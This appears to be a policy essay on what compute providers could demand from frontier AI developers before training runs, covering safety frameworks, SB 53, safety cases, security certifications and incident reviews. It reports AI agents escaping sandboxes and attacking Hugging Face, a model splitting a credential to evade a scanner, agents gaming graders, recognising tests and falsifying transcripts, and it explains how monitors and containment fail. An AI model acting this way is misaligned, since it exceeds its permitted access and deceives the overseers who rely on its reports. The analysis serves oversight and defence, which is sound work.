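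Anthropic's framework changed in a way that matters more to a provider. METR's December comparison used version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it, but the argument would be much weaker if every provider held every developer to the same condition. A provider that had relied on the old pledge would have been relying on a commitment that no longer applied, even though the statement that Anthropic had a framework stayed true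 throughout.

A provider should therefore ask for the version number and date, a quotation of the conditions for halting development, and notice before either changes. A well-organised document is not much reassurance by itself, because a company could produce one by hastily filling in a template. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for example, is a template with placeholders for companies that are not yet at the frontier.

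### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 has made the framework, previously voluntary, a legal requirement for the largest developers. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight.

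The ten topics do not include the decision to start or stop a training run. The closest is the decision to release a model or use it extensively within the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its risk process applies to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use. The thresholds for models still in development are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. A provider that asked OpenAI only about its legally required framework would therefore learn little about a model in training.

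The penalty for breaking SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation, less than six hours' rent for the cluster in the earlier examples, and only the Attorney General can seek it. One provision that would help a provider directly forbids a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The wording isn't limited to public statements, so it would arguably cover a letter to a compute provider. If a provider asked for a signed letter, the Attorney General would have a specific statement to act on if it proved false.

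A developer must publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A provider that relied on this rule alone could learn of a change a month late, perhaps after the run had started.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced a finding on this or any other alleged violation.

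The two sides read the same published text and disagreed about what it required, and a provider would have no better way to settle the question. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks must be among the questions still open a year after the law passed. Until regulators answer it, a developer can help by stating how it interprets the clauses that apply to the run.

### Predicting what the model will do

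Developers can predict very well how an unbuilt model will score on its training task. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how engineers trained small models by the same method, fitted a curve to their results, and extended it to GPT-4's scale. They closely predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. They also made a good prediction of its score on a test of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power.

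Predicting particular abilities is harder. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated the test scores of eleven model families across a tenfold increase in computing power. The predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large collection of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. The larger error matters more here because safety depends on individual tasks. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will succeed at 40% of attempts to break into a certain kind of system, and its framework sets the danger threshold at 50%. If that forecast is 18 points too low, the model will exceed the threshold.

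#### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere described "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and small models lacked entirely. If such jumps are real and common, testing small models will not reveal what a large one can do. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the tests. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under just two scoring methods, which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

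Suppose a task has ten steps and a model scores only if it gets all ten right. At 50% success per step, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95% per step, 60% of the time. Progress on each step is gradual, but the score for the whole task stays near zero and then rises steeply.

Forecasters can therefore measure the steps in small models and calculate when models will be able to do the whole task. But an attacker who needs all ten steps to work gains nothing when only nine do, so the sudden rise in danger is real for anyone who might be harmed. Forecasters also have to know which task to break into steps, so this method doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought of.

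Some abilities may jump regardless of how they are scored. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older forum post, cites evidence that in-context learning (picking up a new task from examples in the prompt) emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. If so, tests on a model trained with a fifth of the computing power could miss a new ability completely.

#### OpenAI's perplexity figures

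In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards. A common measure like this would help with forecasts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it did not train on. It equals e^L, where L is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

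Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's published values of L as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.91 to choosing among 2.5. A small change in L can evidently accompany a large change in what the model can do.

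Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI's models began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. So even the developer with the data could not sign a complete forecast.

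Perplexity also misses much of what makes models more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in that time came from post-training. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for one of its models only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

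Even so, perplexity may be more useful as a limit than as a forecast. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on levels they will not pass until they can prove that their safeguards are adequate, although InfoCom notes that OpenAI left enforcement open. A developer could tell its provider before a run that it will stop at a stated perplexity. Training software records the error continuously, so the developer would know at once when the model reached that value, and an auditor could later find the moment in the logs. An ability threshold is much harder to use this way because someone must design and run a test to find out whether the model has crossed it.

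A developer could also make ordinary forecasts by naming several tests and giving a range for the model's score on each. Anyone with access to the results could check these forecasts, but only after the run. After three or four models, they could see whether the developer always guesses too low.

### Results from the previous model

Evidence that a model is dangerous usually carries over to the next model better than evidence that it is safe. If the last model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, a larger successor probably can too, so the developer should have its safeguards ready on the first day. The successor might have this ability even if the last model did not, since developers build new models to be more capable.

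Developers can predict a model's behaviour less reliably than its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model that had come out less than a month earlier. The new version did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model acts as people want, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. If OpenAI had predicted the new model's alignment from the earlier model's results, its statement would have been wrong even if made in good faith.

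A similar failure occurred with an OpenAI model trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that its existing tests had missed. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The new model searched for an hour, found a weakness, and posted its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed past incidents, the new safeguards appeared to catch considerably more of them, though they still missed some minor ones. OpenAI concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

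Earlier results are most informative when the next model is a modest step from the last, with the same training method, similar tools and tasks of similar length. In August 2026, OpenAI tried to keep the steps small by holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested smaller versions. The company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). A provider could reasonably ask for results from small runs like these because the runs use the new method, even though the results cannot rule out a change at full size.

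#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test transcripts and real ones in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects models to get better at this and current methods of checking alignment to degrade further.

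A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in one real task out of a hundred and behaves the same way under test, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it instead recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, the same 300 tests will find nothing 74% of the time. The developer could truthfully report "no incidents in 300 tests" in either case.

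Models also distort test results by cheating. OpenAI's long-running model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to a problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them from the test's servers. A scanner blocked it for using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later. A score obtained this way overstates the model's skill at the task, and the model could probably cause more trouble than the score indicates.

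A developer that reports earlier results should also report how it looked for test recognition and cheating, and what it found. An outsider can't easily check such a report without the full transcripts, and a model may recognise a test without showing it.

### Safety cases for a training run

Unlike a framework, which is a standing policy, a safety case is an argument about one system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured case that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Most work on safety cases for AI concerns release, but under the proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would also explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

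The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company before training ends. Three smaller claims could support it:

1. The model cannot get out of its sandbox.
2. If it did get out, monitors would notice.
3. If monitors noticed, staff would stop it in time.

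If the sandbox fails one time in a hundred and the monitors miss one escape in ten, the chance of an undetected escape is one in a thousand only if the two failures are independent. A model that can defeat the sandbox may also be able to avoid the monitors, in which case the true figure could be close to one in a hundred. A critic of a safety case should first check whether it wrongly assumes independence.

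Before pre-training, a safety case will rest mostly on containment, because testers can already attack the developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes the same view of research models. The company keeps them in sandboxes on clusters with no live internet access and tests the sandboxes by having its strongest existing models try to break out. However, the new model may be better at escaping than the models that tested the sandbox, as OpenAI's long-running model was.

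#### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

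The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, where a pre-trained model already exists, so they do not settle what a developer should show before pre-training. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a detailed account of what a case has to cover:

- **Training for good behaviour.** Staff and automated tools check the training tasks and the way they are scored, so that the model does not earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
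- **Containment.** Engineers harden the sandbox and the systems around it, testers keep trying to break them, and the company stores records of what its models did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

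By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also brought in four outside organisations. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard testing can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough to test, but they concern existing models, so a developer would need new answers for a new run.

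Mowshowitz thought that the September guidelines would be far better than what came before if OpenAI followed them. He still doubted that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, partly because they rely on lists of known problems, which cannot cover unknown ones. He also wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when safeguards stopped it. This seems right to me, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's intentions, and a company that counts only successful attempts will learn of those intentions only after safeguards have failed.

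A useful safety case describes the sandbox, the monitors and their known weaknesses, which a developer would not want to show a compute provider that also serves its rivals. The provider could instead ask for a signed statement that the case exists, with its date, the names of the reviewers, and confirmation that the training team answered the reviewers' objections.

### Who can stop the run

Nearly every framework names a body that oversees risky decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, several internal councils at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. A developer can easily give a provider the names of these bodies and the written rule that lets each one stop a run.

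The provider wants to know whether they would use that power when it was expensive. Past conduct is the best evidence, and OpenAI's is mixed. The company paused training several times in the summer and autumn of 2026 and gave up the GPT-6.1 Astra release. But months before its agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives set the warnings aside to meet release dates. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). OpenAI says it keeps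 strengthening its practices.

Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and told reporters that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Such a delay is better evidence than one that follows an accident, because nobody outside the company was forcing it to act.

A provider could ask how many times in the past two years someone stopped or delayed a run for safety reasons, who did it, and what happened next. An answer of "never" would mean that nobody had tested the power to stop a run in that period, though it would not prove negligence, particularly at a small company.

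### A statement that a developer could sign

The statements below are for a fictional developer about to start pre-training in June 2027. A careful company could truthfully sign each one.

| The developer states | Checkable before the run? | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 4 of our safety framework, dated 2 March 2027, is on our website. Its conditions for halting development are in Annex A." | Yes | Anyone, by comparing the annex with the website |
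| "We plan to use 2 × 10^26 operations for this model, counting all stages." | Partly | The provider, by comparing the plan with the booking, but not with bookings elsewhere |
| "We followed the framework for our last model, except in the two cases in Annex B." | Partly | An auditor with access to staff and records, who would see a sample |
| "Our last model achieved the scores in Annex C on the dates shown." | Yes | An expert with the checkpoint, who could rerun the tests |
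| "In 4% of those tests it showed signs of recognising a test." | Partly | An expert with the transcripts, though the true figure may be higher |
| "We expect the new model to score between 40% and 65% on the cyber test in Annex D." | No | Anyone with the results, after the run |
| "It may gain dangerous abilities that we have not predicted." | No | Nobody, until one appears |
| "The model will have no internet access during training. Testers found four weaknesses in May, and we have fixed them." | Yes, for the current set-up | A security expert with access to the cluster |
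| "If nobody answers a priority alert within 30 minutes, the run will pause." | Partly | An auditor, by staging an alert; the logs would show later whether it worked every time |
| "Any of the three people in Annex E can stop the run. One of them did so in 2026." | Partly | An auditor, from the written rules and the minutes, but not whether they feel free to do it again |

The line about unpredicted abilities is useful even though nobody can check it and no company would be punished for it. A developer that included it could not later tell the provider, or a court, that it had considered the run free of such risks. Lawyers might resist the line for that reason.

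The attestation does not claim that the model will be safe. Nobody could check such a claim, and a company facing real liability would soon qualify it until it meant very little. Anthropic's recent share offering gives some idea of how this happens. Its chief executive had publicly urged the industry to slow frontier development, but the offering document adds that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz's post on perplexity).

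A provider would probably learn more from the exceptions in Annex B than from anything else in the statement. Any sizable developer will have missed a test or a deadline at some point, so a blank annex suggests that the company either did not look for exceptions or chose not to report them. A provider that refused service over minor exceptions would soon receive only blank annexes, so it would do better to ask what the developer had changed since.

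## Security certifications and the protection of the training cluster

Few of the statements in that attestation have an established checker, but those about security do. Accountants and certification bodies have examined companies' information security for decades, and the larger developers already have reports from them, so a compute provider could ask for these reports immediately.

The provider first has to decide whether it is asking about theft or about the model's own actions. In a theft, an outsider or a disloyal employee copies the weights and can then run the model without the developer's restrictions. The other danger is that the model, during training or testing, acts on systems outside its sandbox. Some measures help with both, such as strict limits on what data can leave the cluster. But the model, unlike a thief, is already inside the cluster and works with tools the developer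 gave it. The standard certificates were designed to address thieves, accidents and careless staff, not a model that attacks its own sandbox.

### What the existing certificates test

| Document | What the examiner looks at | Who issues it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether a company has designed suitable controls, on one date | A licensed accounting firm | No set expiry, but it soon goes out of date |
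| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether those controls also worked over a period, usually three to twelve months | A licensed accounting firm | No set expiry; customers usually expect a new one each year |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security risks | A certification body, normally an accredited one | Three years, with a surveillance audit each year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing its use and development of AI | A certification body, normally an accredited one | Three years, with a surveillance audit each year |
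| FedRAMP authorisation | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security controls | A federal agency, usually after an independent assessor's tests | No fixed end, with continuous monitoring and a yearly assessment |

For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its own controls and an accountant tests them against general criteria. Suppose one control is that managers close a departing employee's accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant checks that a sensible procedure existed on the date of the examination. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 of the year's 200 departures and check when each account was closed. If two were closed late, the accountant lists them as exceptions and may still give a favourable opinion. A provider should therefore read the exceptions, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement. Between reports,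 companies often sign a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the last period ended. This letter is a self-attestation, although it accompanies an audited report.

Under ISO 27001, a company assesses its own security risks and decides which attackers to defend against. It selects controls from a list of 93 or adds others, and justifies any listed controls it leaves out. A certifier can object to an unreasonable risk assessment, but the standard does not require the company to be able to stop any particular kind of attacker.

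ISO 42001, published in December 2023, sounds closest to what a compute provider wants, but it doesn't limit a model's capabilities. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their effects on people and society, and manage its data and suppliers. A developer could meet all these requirements and still train a model that helps people make weapons.

FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, is much more prescriptive, with 156 controls at its Low level and 410 at High. It covers services that the government uses, which don't normally include a cluster reserved for training a developer's next model.

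Developers publish lists of their certifications and audit reports. In 2025 Anthropic listed both types of SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, and an ISO 42001 certificate that the certifier Schellman had issued that January. OpenAI listed ISO 27001 and a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. xAI advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report to business customers, and Google held all four of the documents Anthropic listed for its cloud platform. Federal agencies could use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's authorised clouds, where the FedRAMP authorisation belonged to the compute provider. These lists have probably grown since, so a provider should ask for the current documents. It should also check whether their scope includes the training cluster, since companies mostly seek these certificates to reassure customers of finished services.

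### RAND's five security levels

For a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, prompt software updates |
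| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
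| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built facilities and hardware, planned years ahead |

The hardware limit on outbound data at SL4 works because model weights are large. If the storage system can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 230 days, which gives defenders time to notice.

General security frameworks had moved away from fixed levels, but RAND returned to them because companies that define their own needs can reach very different conclusions about what counts as secure. Letting each organisation decide is reasonable when it bears the loss, but is a problem when a theft would harm everybody else. The same criticism can fairly be made of using ISO 27001 as a condition for compute.

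No one issues a certificate for an SL, however. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and acknowledges that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial. Existing certificates cannot substitute for the higher levels either. SL3 adds about 40 measures to those in SL1 and SL2, and only two of them concern outside standards, one of which is the top tier of the US defence department's scheme for its contractors.

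#### A certified company and a state attacker

In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft held SOC 2 reports, an ISO 27001 certificate and a FedRAMP authorisation for the service. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it and criticised the company's security culture. The examiners may have done their work well, but they had tested routine controls, and the attackers used a stolen key that Microsoft should have retired years earlier.

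The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose 400 researchers can read a model's complete weights, and a manager approved each person's access and reviews it regularly. A certifier would check for those approvals and reviews and find no fault. But an intelligence service could get the weights by bribing, blackmailing or impersonating any one of the 400. RAND considers cutting the number of people with access a critical step at SL3.

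State groups can also try repeatedly. RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of a theft rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 such operations a year.

#### Where developers stand

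In *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart notes that developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", so outsiders can only estimate them. She also mentions that some developers still keep model weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Any developer that does so falls short of SL2, even if it holds security certifications.

Developers do publish their intentions. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to protect its more dangerous models from criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not from state programmes that targeted the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms, but it is the company's own description of its aims, and no outside certificate confirms it.

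In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5, arguing that states and AI-assisted hackers increasingly threaten American AI systems. Specialists have also drafted a first set of SL5 requirements, covering only those that take years to meet, such as building facilities and buying hardware. They want to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and believe that companies cannot add these features to a finished site at short notice.

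A developer that rents its cluster doesn't build the facility or choose its physical security. A compute provider could therefore reasonably ask the developer to meet its share of SL3 as a condition of access, but the provider could not ask for SL5 unless it had already built the facility to that standard.

Protecting the weights does not protect the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to this know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because an employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation.

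### Shared responsibility

Under an arrangement called shared responsibility, a cloud company secures the building, network and hardware, and its customer secures its own accounts, code and staff. A developer's SOC 2 report commonly excludes the controls of the cloud company that hosts its systems, while the cloud company's report lists controls that customers must operate themselves. Both companies can therefore have clean reports even though a necessary control is missing, because each assumed the other was operating it.

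During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task with its own tools) also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a login. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records Modal's confirmation that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Modal had kept its platform secure, and the agents got in through the part that the customer was responsible for securing.

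| Part of the system | What the provider already knows | What it would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Building, guards, hardware | Everything; this is its own work | Nothing |
| Network | How its own network connects to the outside, and how much traffic passes | Which outside connections the developer has allowed, and why |
| Accounts | Which accounts exist on its platform and how they log in | How many people can read the weights, and who reviews that list |
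| Checkpoints | How much storage the customer uses | Whether copies exist elsewhere, including on laptops |
| Staff | Almost nothing | How the developer vets staff and watches for insider theft |
| Sandboxes for models | Little beyond the machines they run on | What a model can reach from inside, who has tested it, and what has gone wrong |

The right-hand column is long because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a provider cannot examine a job in detail without the customer's code and data.

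Developers also have good reason to question their providers' security. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, cloud companies do not consistently disclose flaws that require no action from customers. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish the critical ones, but they decide which flaws are critical. The brief adds that newer companies specialising in AI computing may have less mature security than the largest clouds, and that customers who urgently need scarce chips may not insist on better protection. A developer that moved to such a company to avoid a demanding provider could end up with weaker security in both the provider's systems and its own.

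### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct internet access, but they could still get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. By OpenAI's account, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code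 repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, which its technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), set out:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber test, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
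- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They fixed the weaknesses that they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July another alert led to the discovery. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

The people leading the response on 5 July did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant, although others in the company had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warnings and failing to act on them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the models' behaviour was as much a cause as its security. During training, OpenAI had at times rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways it never intended.

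METR's investigation supports the account of the attack but not of the weeks before it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on 7 to 13 July, so the account of missed warnings rests on OpenAI's word. That account deserves some credit because the admissions are embarrassing. OpenAI's own response was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR reported no undisclosed removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that some of its drafting choices were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

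### The September network-filter incident

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research security after July. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post and was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and, after a successful test, sent 18 questions to a public chatbot. The harm was slight compared with July, but it was the same kind of failure.

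Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI explaining that its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

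A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would pause a run at once if staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In September, staff took about five times as long. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades that followed July as insufficient. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models and added blocks at two independent layers.

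### What a provider could have asked for

Security certificates would not have revealed either problem. OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect customer data or products, so a SOC 2 report on those products could have stayed clean throughout. Safety tests of the released product would also have misled the provider. OpenAI later found that models in the same cyber tests could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and tools, which the July agents lacked.

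It would have been more useful to list every service a model could reach from its sandbox, and everything those services could reach in turn. That list would have included the package service and its route to the internet. It would not have revealed the flaws in that service, some of which were still undiscovered, but it would have contradicted any claim that the agents were cut off from the internet. A security expert might then have asked what would happen if an agent took over the service.

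The provider could also have asked for every alert involving a model in the previous 90 days, and what the developer did about each. If OpenAI had been compiling that list when testing resumed on 7 July, someone would have had to look at the May sighting, the June alert and the July break-in together. This seems to me the evidence most likely to have changed the outcome. The request would help even if the provider didn't understand the answer, but only if the developer searched honestly across teams that may not talk to one another.

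Such a list is reliable only if the logs behind it are. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders or monitors saw. The two findings may describe different records, but a developer should be able to say whether it keeps a copy that its models cannot alter.

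Compute providers could also ask to see the written instructions that set limits on what AI agents may do. OpenAI has described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions outside the test area. The institute thought that the lack of explicit instructions about internet use might have contributed. Checking whether such instructions exist and what they cover takes no technical skill.

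The false assumption in September, that the model had no live internet access, would have been harder to uncover with documents, because OpenAI could have signed a statement saying so and believed it. Only a tester who tried every route out would have found the gap, so the provider would need to know who had attacked the filter, with what tools, and how recently. The failure to stop the run would have been much easier to find, because an auditor could have triggered a false alert during an ordinary run and checked whether the run stopped.

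## What a compute provider could verify itself

Compute providers can verify some things without documents or outside testers, because they already know who is paying, which machines each customer has, and how much power and network traffic those machines use. Heim and colleagues sorted this data into five kinds and considered how a customer could falsify each one. The table summarises their assessment and adds whether each kind of data exists before a run starts.

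| Data | What it can establish | How a customer could falsify it | Available before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is, and perhaps who owns it | Fairly easily, for example through a front company | Yes |
| Billing: number and type of accelerators, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all, since the provider allocates the machines | The booking, but not the use |
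| Cluster measurements: power, traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one job | By changing the job, usually at a cost in speed | No |
| Node measurements: how busy each accelerator and its memory are | Whether the job looks like training | By changing the job, or by forging readings if the customer controls the software that reports them | No |
| Code, training data, model weights | What the developer trained and tested | Not applicable, since the provider normally cannot see them | Only if the developer shares them |

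Only the identity details and the booking can inform a decision to start a run. The measurements come later and are mainly useful for catching false declarations, such as when a customer said it would serve a finished model but is training a new one.

### Identity and billing

Customers can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves, but few customers rent enough machines for frontier training, so the provider has the resources to investigate each one. Heim and colleagues suggest using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on whoever ultimately owns the client company.

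The remote-access rule of November 2026 already pushes foreign data centres in this direction. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so it does not apply to a Chinese company renting machines in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

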